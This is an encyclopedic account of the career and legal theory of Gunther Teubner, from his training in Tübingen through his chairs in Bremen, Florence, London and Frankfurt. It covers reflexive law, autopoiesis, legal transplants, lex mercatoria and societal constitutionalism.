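# Gunther Teubner: his career and work, from Tübingen to Frankfurt

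## Legal training and the first chair: Tübingen, Berkeley and Bremen, 1963–1981

Gunther Teubner (born 1944) is a German sociologist of law and a scholar of private law, the law between private parties (chiefly contract, tort, property and company law). His books apply the social theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to legal questions. He held chairs in Bremen, Florence, London and Frankfurt, where he is now professor emeritus. He continued to publish into his eighties. In *Sociological Jurisprudence in Practice* (Teubner, 2025), he examined recent decisions of European courts and asked whether sociological insights would have led the judges to different results.

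Teubner has also written about software agents, programs that make decisions nobody has fixed in advance, such as concluding a contract. When a program concludes a contract, somebody has to decide whose act it was. This is an old kind of question for private lawyers, who have always had to settle who can be a party to a contract or owe damages. They long ago admitted companies and associations, which are not human beings either. Teubner spent much of his first decade as a scholar working on associations.

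The fullest account of Teubner's career is his own, *My Numerous Detours* (Teubner, 2024), written in reply to a special issue on his work. Looking back over half a century, he describes emigrating from both Germany and legal doctrine, the ordered body of concepts and rules lawyers use to interpret and apply the law, and eventually returning to both. For the early years, the dates of his publications do not quite fit the order of this story.

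### The road to a German chair

A German law student finishes university with a state examination, trains for some years in courts and other legal practice, and then sits a second state examination, which qualifies them to become a judge or practising lawyer. A professorship traditionally also requires a doctorate and the habilitation, a second major thesis and examination that confers the *venia legendi*, the permission to teach specified subjects.

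According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Curriculum vitae*, Teubner studied law at Göttingen and Tübingen from 1963 to 1967 and passed the first examination in Tübingen in 1967. For the next four years he was both a court trainee and a junior member of the Tübingen law faculty, and he also wrote his doctoral thesis. He received the doctorate in 1970 and passed the second examination, in Stuttgart, in 1971. The Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Teubner, Gunther*, in a regional reference work, dates the doctorate to 1971, the year the thesis was published as a book. From 1972 to 1974 he was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, where he took an M.A. in Law and Society. He then returned to Tübingen. Academia Europaea's CV, *Gunther Teubner*, adds that he worked part-time for a commercial law firm in Stuttgart while writing his habilitation thesis. He completed the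 habilitation in 1977, which gave him permission to teach civil and commercial law, corporation law and legal sociology. Both CVs list a professorship in Frankfurt that year, followed by the chair in Bremen.

Teubner had come to law with reservations, because the failure of his father's generation under the Nazi regime had made him suspicious of the legal profession's political opportunism. He planned to study philosophy and sociology alongside law to understand the society that law serves. Studying all three at once proved too much, so he put off sociology until Berkeley.

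### Tübingen's teachers and a court trainee's doubts

Teubner was first drawn to the structure of legal doctrine, which Joachim Gernhuber presented in lectures that Teubner remembers as rhetorically brilliant. Tübingen was then a stronghold of post-war doctrine. National Socialist jurists had subordinated private law to the collective, and the Tübingen scholars responded by returning to individual autonomy and rebuilding the classical concepts on it. Teubner learned from this to see a contract as a self-contained structure, separate from politics and society.

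Two other theorists influenced him in the opposite direction. Josef Esser argued that judges interpret a legal norm in light of a socially formed pre-understanding, which they then revise in light of the norm. He took this circular model from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Ludwig Raiser reinterpreted individual rights as parts of social institutions. Both men worked within doctrine but opened it to outside ideas, and for a time this approach satisfied Teubner.

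In *Three Encounters with Niklas Luhmann*, Teubner (2023) recalls that in 1968, as a trainee with an unfinished dissertation, he saw that legal arguments did not determine judges' decisions, satisfy the parties or settle their conflicts. Legal sociology seemed to him no better, consisting of irrelevant fact-gathering or artificial exercises in theory. Then he read a short article on norms in sociological perspective by Luhmann, who was then little known. Luhmann agreed with the critics that legal methods of attributing acts and responsibility do not stand up as science, but he drew the opposite conclusion from theirs, that the artificiality of doctrine is useful. When a social or moral conflict looks insoluble, lawyers can restate it in terms that are foreign to the people involved but allow somebody to decide it. Two neighbours who have loathed each other for years, for example, become the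 parties to a claim about a boundary line. Teubner writes that the "absurd legal doctrine" suddenly made sense.

### Luhmann's theory of society

Luhmann (1927–1998) had studied law and worked in public administration before he became a sociologist at Bielefeld. He held that society consists of communications rather than people. A conversation, for example, requires two living, thinking people, but it contains only what one of them utters and the other takes up, not their digestion or the thoughts they keep to themselves. In Luhmann's theory, people are likewise indispensable to society as a whole but belong to its environment. Each communication connects to earlier ones and makes later ones possible.

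In modern society these communications fall into large specialised groups called function systems, which include law, politics, the economy and science. Each has its own logic and its own leading distinction: legal or illegal in law, payment or non-payment in the economy. A judgment that orders a buyer to pay is an event in both systems but has a different meaning in each, and no central body coordinates the two. This changes what lawyers can expect of a statute. A legislature could instruct a society made up of people and punish those who disobeyed, but if society consists of function systems, a new rule enters the economy as one more item in a calculation of costs, and the legislature cannot dictate the result. Critics object that Luhmann assumed such systems are closed to one another without ever demonstrating it, and that a theory that places human beings outside society explains little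 about why people act. The further idea that a system such as law produces its own elements (autopoiesis) became central to Teubner's work only in Florence.

### General clauses and the limits of opinion surveys

Teubner's doctoral thesis concerns general clauses, the deliberately open statutory rules that most obviously open German private law to society. One of several in the German Civil Code (BGB) makes a transaction void if it offends against "good morals", and leaves the judge to determine what those are. As its subtitle indicates, the thesis examines what empirical social research can and cannot do to make the good-morals clauses more precise. The question was under discussion at the time. German courts already used opinion surveys to decide trademark disputes, as Rehbinder (1976) noted in an essay on empirical research in the application of law. They were far more reluctant to use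 such research in other areas, although it had long been common knowledge that lawyers rely on sociological arguments when they apply general clauses, fill gaps in a statute or interpret it by its purpose.

By his later account, Teubner found that such a clause can refer the judge to society in a range of ways. At one end, the judge takes over a norm that some part of society already follows. At the other, the judge makes new law, in close contact with the process by which the public forms its opinion. The two nouns of the title, *Standards und Direktiven in Generalklauseln* (1971), seem to mark this range. The range also suggests where the limits in the subtitle lie. A survey can establish that a norm exists and how many people hold it, but it is much less help to a judge who has to make a rule on a matter people are still undecided about.

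### Berkeley, and a book that comes out of order

Teubner found Berkeley's noisy debates a relief after the solitude of German research, and the sociologist Philip Selznick a greater one. In 1969 Selznick had published a book on justice in industry, about how far employees of a large organisation could claim legal protection against those who ran it. In his programme, sociological jurisprudence, he argued that contract and company law need a systematic analysis of the social institutions they deal with. Besides counting and surveying, this meant asking what norms an institution such as the workplace contains, and whether lawyers have concepts ready when social conditions create an opening for legal change. In his thesis, Teubner had looked for the points at which social facts enter a finished body of doctrine. Selznick's approach gave him a way to start with the institution and fit legal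 concepts to it.

In 1975, however, he published *Gegenseitige Vertragsuntreue* ("Mutual Breach of Contract"), which he himself calls strictly doctrinal and which does not discuss politics or society. It deals with a classic puzzle of exchange contracts, in which each side promises something in return for the other's promise. If a seller delivers late and the buyer then wrongly refuses to pay, can the seller, who broke the contract first, still use the rights that the buyer's breach would normally give? Teubner treated such cases as stages of an escalation within the contract, each disturbing its purpose further, and worked out detailed rules for them.

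According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of Publications*, this doctrinal book appeared four years after the thesis and a year after the Berkeley degree. In *My Numerous Detours*, however, Teubner uses it to represent his early period under Gernhuber, before the "gnawing doubts" that led him to Esser, Raiser and the thesis. He may have written much of it earlier. In the year it appeared, he also published an article on "responsive" doctrine and the control of legal decisions by their consequences, and another on the compensation of commercial agents in German-English trade. Judging by these publications, he seems to have worked on doctrine and sociology at the same time rather than converted from one to the other, as a young lawyer with a habilitation to earn and a part-time job in a commercial practice.

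### Democracy inside associations

Teubner's habilitation thesis grew directly out of his work at Berkeley, where he had written his M.A. thesis on the public status of private associations. It appeared in 1978 as *Organisationsdemokratie und Verbandsverfassung* ("Organisational Democracy and the Constitution of Associations"), and its subtitle limits it to associations that matter politically, such as trade unions, employers' federations or professional bodies. These are legally private, and German private law had only rudimentary rules about how they should run themselves.

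Teubner's argument starts from the contingency theory of organisational sociology, which holds that external conditions largely determine a formal organisation's structure. A federation that helps to make public policy operates under very different conditions from a choral society. Teubner therefore argued that once a private association takes on public functions, in politics or another function system, its internal legal structure has to change fundamentally, and private law should push it much further towards internal democracy than the existing rules did.

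This argument has a gap, at least in the short form in which he retells it. Contingency theory explains how organisations adapt, but it does not guarantee that they adapt towards democracy. A federation that bargains with a ministry has good reason to strengthen its leaders, who must be able to promise that the members will go along. Justifying elections and a protected opposition requires a further premise, roughly that whoever exercises public power owes the people affected a say. Selznick's sort of jurisprudence allows such premises because it includes normative inquiry, but they do not follow from organisational sociology. Teubner continued to work on this problem in his next articles, in 1978 and 1979, which are about opposition within associations under neo-corporatism, the arrangement in which the state makes policy together with large organised interests.

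In the 1970s, Germans were debating whether parliament should pass a special statute on associations. Teubner's essay on the reform debate first appeared in a company-law journal in 1975. It reappeared for general readers as "Democracy in Associations Through Law?" in the 26 February 1977 issue of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a supplement to the weekly *Das Parlament*, alongside essays by political scientists and others (von Alemann, Teubner and colleagues, 1977). In 1981 the International Sociological Association gave him its Leon Petrazycki prize for the best book in legal sociology of 1976–80. The CVs do not give the book's title, but his habilitation thesis is the only book he published in those years. He returned to associations much later, when he asked what sort of legal person a software agent might be.

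### Bremen

When Teubner accepted the chair in Bremen, a Tübingen professor asked him whether he wanted to break himself. The university was new and radical, and its law school was one of the places where West Germany was trying out a different legal education. Teubner's own training had separated university study from court practice, with an examination in between, but Bremen's students moved between courses and legal practice, learned some social science with their law, and spent their last semesters on long projects. Teubner, who had co-written an article on teamwork in legal training in 1971, enjoyed it. Ordinary German legal education later adopted parts of the model. His colleagues included Ulrich Preuss, Karl-Heinz Ladeur, Christian Joerges and Gert Brüggemeier, whom he counts among the most exciting legal minds of the 1968 generation.

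Teubner's main piece of writing from these years is his 1980 commentary on section 242 of the German Civil Code, which runs to about sixty pages in the *Alternativkommentar*. German lawyers use commentaries that explain a code section by section, and the *Alternativkommentar* was intended as a different kind. Section 242 obliges a debtor to perform as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. Courts had built an enormous case law on this one sentence. Teubner sorted the cases by three kinds of social institution to which good faith ties the contract.

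He called the first interaction morality, the decencies people owe each other when they deal directly. A creditor violates it by soothing a debtor into missing a deadline and then insisting on the deadline. The second is the market or organisation to which the contract belongs, with its trade usages and its duties among members. The third consists of the function systems, whose demands can conflict with what the parties agreed. A 1982 article extends this idea by treating the collapse of a contract's basis, as when a political upheaval makes the bargain pointless, as a conflict between the contract and such a system. Under this scheme the judge needs a theory of how society is structured before sorting the cases, whereas in the 1971 thesis the judge looked to norms and opinions that a researcher could in principle collect.

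He also fell out with some of the other contributors over this point. They wanted an alternative doctrine that interpreted private law in favour of particular social interests. Teubner thought this a false politicisation of private law and wanted to draw the alternative from social theory. His opponents could reply that choosing a theory, in his case Luhmann's, was political too.

The Bremen law school regarded Luhmann as a reactionary. Teubner does not explain why, but the reasons are easy to guess. Thousands of sociology students had studied the debate between Luhmann and the critical theorist Jürgen Habermas, as Rossbach recalls in *The Spiritual Foundations of Modern Systems Theory*. Habermas portrayed systems theory as a technology for maintaining the existing order. Many on the left saw law as an instrument of power, while Luhmann defended its autonomy. His theory also had no place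 for a class or movement that could change society as a whole. Teubner's colleagues objected to the same thing in Luhmann that had attracted Teubner ten years earlier, in 1968.

He says that he escaped the resulting turmoil by "fleeing to beautiful Florence", but the essay leaves out the year in between, 1980–81, when he was a visiting professor at Berkeley on a German research grant. Sources disagree on how long he was in Bremen. Goethe University Frankfurt and Academia Europaea both date the chair from 1977 to 1993. *Teubner, Gunther*, a profile by the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, the Italian academy of sciences, ends it in 1981, and the Niedersächsische Bibliographie in 1980. Teubner himself speaks of four years. The longer dates probably include time when he held the post formally while on leave, since the same CVs also list him as an assistant in Tübingen during the two years he spent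 studying in California. Given the year at Berkeley, he can hardly have taught regularly in Bremen after 1980. From 1981 he was a professor at the European University Institute in Florence, and he seems to have formally kept the Bremen chair until he moved to London in 1993.

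## Florence and London: law as a self-producing system and law without a state, 1981–1998

In 1981 Teubner became professor of private law and legal sociology at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university that the member states of the European Communities had set up near Florence. He headed its law department in 1984–85 and later called his time there the happiest of his professional life. Sources give different end dates for this post, ranging from 1991 to 1994. Goethe University Frankfurt gives 1994 and lists him as an external professor of the institute from then on.

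His colleagues in Florence came from the French, English and Italian legal traditions, and by his own account they tempered some of his German enthusiasm for theory. Yet he committed himself to Luhmann's theory there. Until then he had looked for places where private law could use social science. Now he wanted a theory of law as a whole, and this led him to doubt that legislation alone could change society.

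### What legislators can do when commands fail

Western governments believed in planning for most of the 1960s. Marc Mölders, writing in Bora and Kretschmann's *Soziologische Theorien des Rechts* (2024), mentions the planning staff in Willy Brandt's chancellery and a federal budgeting system that the US government gave up in 1971. Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to run the whole economy in real time over a computer network. By the end of the 1970s, scholars were writing about statutes that officials failed to carry out.

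Teubner explained such failures with Luhmann's theory of function systems. Suppose a parliament limits a factory's emissions and sets a fine for exceeding the limit. The factory's managers treat the fine as a cost, and they pay it if that is cheaper than buying a filter, given the chance of an inspection. Parliament can raise the fine until the factory closes, or add exceptions and technical detail until the courts can no longer apply the statute consistently. Teubner called this the regulatory trilemma, in which a command that goes beyond what regulation can achieve either has no effect, harms the field it was meant to improve, or harms the law itself.

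Teubner (1982) first set out an alternative in a working paper at the institute, *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, which became a journal article a year later. Legal theorists already distinguished two kinds of modern law. Under formal law, courts enforce whatever the parties have agreed. Under substantive law, which grew with the welfare state, the legislature prescribes a result, such as a maximum rent. Selznick and his co-author Philippe Nonet in America, and Habermas and Luhmann in Germany, had all written about a crisis of formal law, but they disagreed about what was wrong and what would follow. Teubner combined elements of their models and identified a third kind, which he called reflexive law. Under reflexive law, legislators restrain themselves by leaving the result to the people in the field and regulating how they reach it: who takes part, what they have to disclose,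 who decides and who can object.

In 1984 he developed the idea with Helmut Willke (1945–2024), a sociologist at Bielefeld, in the article "Kontext und Autonomie" ("Context and Autonomy"). They argued that a liberal market gives the function systems freedom but does little to coordinate them, while socialist planning coordinates them but cripples them. They wanted both, and thought this possible if each system had some internal mechanism for taking account of the others that depend on it. Willke's part proposed negotiating bodies in which all the affected parties would work out common rules. In Teubner's part, lawyers would supply the procedures and the division of powers for these bodies, and for decision-making inside each field, without taking responsibility for every outcome.

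German environmental law already contained something similar. Operators of larger polluting plants have to appoint an environmental officer, who monitors emissions, reports to the management every year and comments on planned investments. The officer cannot give orders, but has to tell the managers how a new process will affect the air before they choose it. As an insider, the officer can explain this in terms of costs and machinery that they understand. An obvious weakness is that managers who don't want interference can appoint someone who won't interfere. Eckard Rehbinder, an environmental lawyer, used the officer's role in 1988 to examine how reflexive law works in practice.

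### Blankenburg, Luhmann and other critics

The sociologist Erhard Blankenburg, in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984), attacked the claim that law was evolving in this direction. He argued that new procedures had repeatedly brought more substantive and formal rules with them instead of replacing substantive rules, so a doctrine of legal restraint could hardly rely on procedure. He also denied that Teubner's thesis followed from Luhmann or Habermas, and suspected that talk of evolution was a way of making a legal programme look inevitable. The example of the environmental officer lends him some support, because German legislators kept the emission limits when they added the officer.

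Teubner replied in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* that he was using the idea of self-referring systems as a "strictly heuristic device", to see what hypotheses and recommendations it would yield. That is a reasonable use of a theory, but it is more modest than claiming an evolutionary trend, and it seems to abandon part of the position Blankenburg was attacking.

Luhmann responded in "Some Problems with Reflexive Law", which appeared in German in 1985 and in English in 1992 in a volume that Teubner co-edited. He called the proposal courageous but rejected most of it. He accepted that autonomous systems could be moved to reflect on themselves, since otherwise they would never adapt and survive, but he thought that setting up negotiating bodies to make them do so was still too direct. Law, he argued, was also a closed system and could regulate only itself. Any consequences for legal doctrine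 or policy would come indirectly, through very abstract theory.

Teubner and Willke had themselves said that regulators and regulated both operate as closed systems, so the disagreement was about how much anyone can plan under that condition. Teubner's position seems more useful. A legislature that cannot determine how a firm will react can still find out which procedures more often provoke a good reaction, just as a teacher who cannot put a thought into a pupil's head can learn which questions help. The argument remains open forty years later. Ubilla (2024), in *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms*, looks for common ground between the two men and finds it only case by case.

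Other critics thought the approach too pessimistic about government. Peter Nahamowitz held that the damage done by capitalism called for more state control of the economy, and that trust in self-regulation was the basic mistake. Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, who studied how policies come about, objected that systems theorists had forgotten people, such as the company lawyer who can read both a balance sheet and a writ and so can interpret between the economy and the law. Teubner answered indirectly in 1989, while discussing a similar proposal by the economist Michael Hutter. He argued that people at a negotiating table speak for organisations, and that nobody there can speak for "the economy" or "the law". Their organisations still have to turn what they agree into legal and economic decisions before it reaches the wider systems, where it may have no effect. This persuaded few scholars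 of regulation. Mölders quotes the legal sociologist Klaus Röhl's verdict that Mayntz and Scharpf won on every point, although he adds that much of the later research on "governance", including its interest in negotiating bodies, was already there in the 1984 article.

### Law as a chain of legal acts

*Law as an Autopoietic System* (German 1989, English 1993) gives the theory behind this. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had coined the word autopoiesis, "self-production", for the way a living cell uses its components to make new ones. Luhmann applied the idea to society, and Teubner asked what law would have to consist of if it produced itself in the same way.

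Teubner thought that law consisted of legal acts rather than norms, the answer lawyers usually give. These acts, such as judgments, statutes and above all contracts, change the legal position simply by taking place. A lease, for example, binds the tenant because a statute lets people make leases, and the statute is valid because a parliament passed it by a procedure that earlier legal acts had laid down. When the tenant stops paying, a court gives judgment on the lease, a bailiff acts on the judgment, and another court may cite it next year. Every act in the chain gets its legal force from earlier ones and makes later ones possible. Norms are the structure that these acts use and gradually revise through use. For Teubner, the advantage of this view was that it treated law as a system always in motion, set going by conflicts in society.

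In this sense law is closed, because only a legal act can produce a legal result. Teubner's essay *"And God Laughed …"*, which the *German Law Journal* republished in 2011, begins with a story from the Talmud that illustrates this. Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a question of religious law, calls on a tree to move, a stream to run backwards and the walls of the schoolhouse to bend, and all three happen. Finally a voice from heaven declares him right. The other rabbis disregard it, because the Torah says that one must follow the majority. God laughs and admits defeat. What counts as a legal argument is itself a question of law, even when the argument comes from God, who gave the law.

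Events outside the legal system can still "irritate" it, Luhmann's term for a disturbance to which a system responds in its own way. An economist may show a court that a certain clause in supply contracts keeps prices low. That finding has no legal effect until a lawyer fits it into doctrine, for example as part of what is reasonable between merchants, and by then it may have changed so much that the economist would not recognise it. Teubner had once sympathised with the idea of a unified social science that would include law. He now conceded that sociologists and economists can prompt lawyers to rethink the law but cannot transfer their findings directly into it.

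Teubner did not fully agree with Luhmann. Luhmann held that a system is either autopoietic or not, whereas Teubner thought that law had become autonomous by degrees, as legal procedures, acts, norms and doctrine each began to refer to themselves and then linked up. A sceptic might ask what evidence could count against either version if every outside influence on a court can be described as an irritation. Teubner came closest to testing the theory in a study of what English lawyers would do with a foreign rule, which he wrote after moving to England.

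### The Kahn-Freund chair

From 1993 to 1998 Teubner held the Otto Kahn-Freund chair of comparative law and legal theory at the London School of Economics. Kahn-Freund (1900–1979) was a labour-court judge in Berlin until the Nazis dismissed him in 1933. He fled to London, taught at the LSE and later at Oxford, and did more than anyone to make labour law an academic subject in Britain. The appointment of a German to a chair named after him was controversial in London's Jewish community, which eventually accepted it.

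Teubner taught English contract law using German methods. He arranged the cases, which seemed chaotic to him, into a system and drilled his students in the step-by-step technique German students use to solve legal problems. The students came from many countries and, he felt, were "not ungrateful". He also joined the disputes among London's legal theorists, between the left-liberals at LSE and the radicals at Birkbeck College, and began to read Luhmann against the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. His British colleagues' cool response to his own ideas amazed him.

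### Good faith in English law

In 1993 the European Community adopted a directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. The directive treats a term as unfair when it tilts the contract heavily against the consumer in a way that good faith forbids. Britain issued regulations to implement it in 1994, which took effect in July 1995. German lawyers knew the concept of good faith well, and Teubner had written a long commentary on it in Bremen. But in *Walford v Miles* (1992), a case about the sale of a photographic business, the House of Lords had rejected a duty to negotiate in good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

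Lawyers argued about whether English law would accept or reject the transplant. In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) thought "transplant" was the wrong metaphor, because a transplanted kidney remains a kidney. A foreign rule disturbs the lawyers who receive it. They have to work out what it means in terms of the law they know, and in doing so they change both the rule and the law around it.

Comparative lawyers disagreed about how far legal rules can be moved between societies. Pierre Legrand held that they cannot be moved, because a rule's meaning belongs to the legal culture it comes from. The historian Alan Watson pointed to centuries of successful borrowing between very different societies, which he attributed to lawyers' preference for citing an existing authority over inventing something new. To get past this dispute, Teubner drew on Kahn-Freund's distinction between rules that can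 be moved like a carburettor from one engine to another and rules with organic ties to their surroundings. Kahn-Freund, writing in the early 1970s, was thinking mainly of ties to politics, and for that reason warned against importing American collective labour law into Britain. Teubner added ties to the other function systems. Some private law has little to do with party politics but is closely tied to how firms do business, and a new rule of that kind will not work as intended unless business changes too.

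Good faith is tied to both a style of legal reasoning and an economy. German judges had used section 242 to adapt the rather formal civil code of 1900 to the upheavals of the following century, and professors had sorted their decisions into an elaborate system. In that system, good faith adds duties to a contract, such as informing or protecting the other side. It stops people from abusing their rights, as when someone insists on a right after behaving as if they had given it up. It also lets a court rewrite a contract that no longer fits changed circumstances. Teubner predicted that English judges would look closely at the facts of recurring relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, and work out by analogy what good faith required in each, rather than build a system like the German one. They would use broad principles as loose supporting arguments.

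Teubner also predicted that the same words in a directive would have different effects in Germany and Britain because their economies differ. German firms tend to deal with each other over long periods and through strong trade associations, so a legal duty to cooperate supports what they already expect of each other. British firms rely more on competition and on dealing at arm's length, so the same duty would be imposed on them from outside. An attempt to unify European contract law would therefore create new differences. Peter Hall and David Soskice reprinted the essay in 2001 in *Varieties of Capitalism*, a book about this contrast between economies.

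Later cases fit the legal half of the forecast quite well. Van Dunné (2015), in *On a Clear Day, You Can See the Continent*, describes two High Court decisions that reopened the question. In one, *Yam Seng* (2013), the judge implied a duty of good faith into a distribution agreement for Manchester United toiletries and derived its content from the facts of that relationship. The other concerned a hospital's catering contract, and the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in the same year. According to *Chapter 15 in essence*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, English lawyers still object that a general duty would be uncertain and would put off foreign businesses that choose English law for their contracts. The economic half of the forecast is harder to check, because English legal habits alone would lead one to expect the courts' caution, whatever the state of British capitalism.

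### Ehrlich's Bukovina and the law of merchants

Globalisation also unsettled Teubner's thinking while he was in London. Guibentif (2015), in *Theorien und Menschen im Werk von Gunther Teubner*, observes that debates in social theory largely dropped out of Teubner's work in the 1990s because events after the fall of the Berlin Wall had overtaken them. In *The King's Many Bodies* (1997), Teubner himself wrote that globalisation, not Derrida or Luhmann, had broken up the hierarchy of law with the state at the top.

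Teubner turned to a half-forgotten Austrian, Eugen Ehrlich (1862–1922), to understand the new situation. From 1896 Ehrlich taught Roman law at Czernowitz in the Bukovina, then the far eastern edge of the Habsburg empire and now partly in Ukraine (Jost 2025). Auer and Seinecke (2024), in *Eugen Ehrlich*, present him as a founder of legal sociology. The Austrian civil code applied in the Bukovina, but Ehrlich noticed that people often lived by other rules. Under the code children owned what they earned, yet in Romanian peasant families the father collected their wages from the employer at the end of the month, and the children thought it unheard of to object. Ehrlich called such rules "living law" and concluded that law develops mainly in society and only secondarily through the state.

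In *Global Bukowina* (1997), Teubner argued that Ehrlich had been wrong about Austria but would turn out to be right about the world. He contrasted Ehrlich's view with those of Bill Clinton, then president of the United States, and Immanuel Kant, who both expected global law to follow from an international political order. But the economy, science, technology and sport had become global much faster than politics, and each was producing its own rules. Ehrlich's villagers had drawn their law from shared customs, whereas the new living law came from specialised networks whose members might share only a trade, such as shipping.

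The test case was *lex mercatoria*, the law merchant, which consists of the rules that international traders make through standard contracts, codes of conduct and private arbitration. Lawyers had disagreed about it since the 1960s. A mainly French group regarded it as a legal order independent of any state, while British and American opponents called it a phantom invented by a few Sorbonne professors. The opponents argued that private people can make binding rules only if a state authorises them, and that rules without a territory and a police force are not law. Teubner agreed with the French that *lex mercatoria* was an independent legal order, but he found their reasons poor. Some of them appealed to ancient custom, though most of the rules are recent and were made deliberately. Others imagined the world's merchants as a guild that could expel its members.

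Teubner's own test for telling law from social norms was whether the people involved judge conduct as legal or illegal. If a supplier delivers late, the buyer can respond economically by taking the business elsewhere, or socially by complaining of bad manners. Once the buyer claims that the supplier broke the contract and owes damages, the two are arguing about law, whether or not a state wrote the rule. For Teubner, a rule is global because of the validity people claim for it, even if a national court has to enforce the award.

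That left the question of what makes the contract binding if no state's law stands behind it. "We agree that our agreement is valid" is circular. Teubner found that the people who draft international contracts had dealt with the problem in practice. They include rules for recognising and interpreting the other rules, and they refer back to existing model contracts and forward to future disputes. Most importantly, they send disputes to arbitrators, who rule on whether the contract is valid, although their own authority comes from that same contract. The arrangement is still circular, but it now involves two institutions that can check each other, and arbitrators' decisions begin to work like an official law above the contracts. In the purest cases, the body that drafted the model contract also runs the tribunal. Teubner recognised that law so closely tied to one industry is exposed to that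 industry's interests, and that its guarantees of a fair procedure are weak.

The test works best where there is an arbitrator. It works less well when a trade association expels a member for breaking its code, because the members may well disagree about whether the expulsion is a legal penalty, club discipline or a business decision.

Rabault (2024), in *'Global Bukovina'*, returned to Ehrlich in light of this essay. He reads Ehrlich as an opponent of legal "creationism", the belief that law needs a maker and that the state has taken over God's role. In Rabault's account, living law evolves without a designer. He agrees with Teubner that it now comes from specialised networks and no longer from the families and local associations that Ehrlich had in mind.

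Teubner welcomed this but thought that it explained too little. Rabault's account, in which order grows gradually from below, as in the work of the economist Friedrich von Hayek, explains how norms appear, but any kind of norm might grow that way. Teubner replied that law begins when somebody uses such a norm to decide a dispute as legal or illegal, for instance in an arbitration. This turns ordinary communication into a legal act, and later legal acts can connect to it. Ehrlich had tried to distinguish law from other norms by people's feelings, arguing that a breach of law provokes a different kind of outrage from a breach of manners, and generations of lawyers made fun of him for it. With Teubner's test, researchers can at least look in the files for decisions that apply a norm in this way.

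## Frankfurt: constitutions outside the state, honours and retirement, from 1998

In 1998 Teubner became professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt, and he held the chair until 2009. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, he kept a connection to London throughout this period as Centennial Visiting Professor at the LSE. From 2007 to 2012 he was a principal investigator in "Normative Orders", a large research cluster at Frankfurt.

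Teubner had argued in "Global Bukowina" that merchants in global trade and their arbitrators can make law without a state. A state's constitution limits what its lawmakers may do to other people, but nothing comparable obviously limits a trade association or an arbitral tribunal. He responded to this problem with societal constitutionalism, the view that social fields outside the state, such as the economy or the internet, have constitutions of their own or need them.

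### Sciulli and the Frankfurt jurists

Teubner (2016), in *Societal Constitutionalism*, credits the American sociologist David Sciulli with the first developed theory of this kind. Sciulli started from Max Weber's account of modern life as increasingly rational and tightly organised, and thought that this trend encouraged authoritarianism throughout society. He looked for what had held the trend back and found "collegial formations", bodies such as the professions, whose members deliberate and make norms together. Hospital doctors, for example, may refuse a manager's instruction because it breaks their profession's rules.

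Frankfurt had its own, older tradition. Hugo Sinzheimer, the labour lawyer who had taught Kahn-Freund, and the market liberal Franz Böhm both wrote about an "economic constitution". Sinzheimer wanted employees to share in running the economy, while Böhm wanted strong rules against cartels and monopolies so that competition would keep private power in check. Rudolf Wiethölter, a private-law scholar of the next generation, asked how the law could take a field's autonomy seriously and still control it. He imagined a form of control like counselling, for when people can no longer help themselves.

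Teubner took from these three the idea that private law can serve constitutional functions, and from Sciulli the idea that these functions extend well beyond the economy.

### What counts as a constitution

Many constitutional lawyers reserve the word "constitution" for states, and Dieter Grimm and Martin Loughlin have defended that usage at length. Teubner thinks it reflects the time when modern constitutions began. Bodies between the citizen and the state had lost their legitimacy after feudalism, so constitutional thinkers dealt only with the state and private individuals. Large companies and then worldwide organisations came later, and they fit neither category.

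Teubner holds that a field has a constitution only if it meets two conditions. First, the people in it must apply its own means of communication to itself. Politicians do this when they use power to control power, as when a parliament removes a government. Central banks do it when they use money to control money, by changing what commercial banks pay to borrow. Scientists do it when they investigate how reliable their methods are. Second, higher-ranking legal rules must secure these arrangements. A central bank's statute would qualify because it gives legal form to the control of money by money, but a supermarket's terms of sale would not. Teubner finds early constitutions of this sort in the World Trade Organization (WTO), in *lex mercatoria*, and in ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names.

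Chris Thornhill, a sociologist of constitutions who translated the 2016 essay into English, accepts that constitutions exist outside the state but ties them to power. He thinks people need a constitution only where they communicate through power. Teubner replies that a constitution of science must cover how researchers test claims as well as who runs the institute. That seems right about science, but the wider definition has a drawback. A state's constitution is usually presented as authorised by the people, whereas nobody voted for *lex mercatoria*. In 2018 Teubner devoted an article to whether transnational constitutions can do without democracy.

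### From freeing a field to limiting it

Teubner's 1980s proposal, reflexive law, was mainly meant to help social fields govern themselves. He now considers it harder, and more urgent, to stop them from damaging their surroundings. Firms press for more profit, politicians for more power and researchers for more reputation, and none of these pressures has a natural limit. In 2016 he and Isabell Hensel wrote about pharmaceutical groups that manipulate scientific publications. The manipulation increases the groups' sales, but doctors can no longer rely on journals to find out whether a drug works, and giving the industry more freedom to regulate itself would hardly help.

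Teubner had already explained why a direct command from parliament often fails too, so he takes as his model the way the state learned to limit its own power. Politicians and judges did this by political means, for instance through human rights, and he asks whether businesses or scientists could do something similar. Protest, legislation and court judgments would put pressure on a field until the people in it changed its basic rules. Courts alone can achieve little more than what he calls "learning pressures". He expects real change mostly when a catastrophe is close and a great many people demand it.

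*Constitutional Fragments*, published in English and German in 2012, also considers how each field should be organised internally. Teubner warns against turning a whole field into a single hierarchy, as totalitarian governments tried to do. He argues that its professional organisations need a less organised public that can surprise them, such as voters, patients, audiences or believers. A good constitution would let both sides argue about what the field is for and what harm it does. This is easier to picture in medicine, where patients have organised for decades, than in derivatives trading, where most of the people affected have never heard of the product.

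### When two regimes collide

Fields that make their own law also come into conflict with each other. In 2004 Teubner and Andreas Fischer-Lescano published the article "Regime-Collisions", and a German book followed in 2006. A transnational regime is a body of rules and tribunals for one field, such as world trade or sport, that crosses state borders. International lawyers were worried that law was breaking up into such regimes, and Teubner and Fischer-Lescano called the search for legal unity "vain" in their subtitle. If a country bans the import of a food that its doctors consider dangerous, trade lawyers will see the ban as an obstacle to trade, while health officials will see it as a precaution. No court has authority over both groups, and creating one would not remove the conflict between commerce and medicine.

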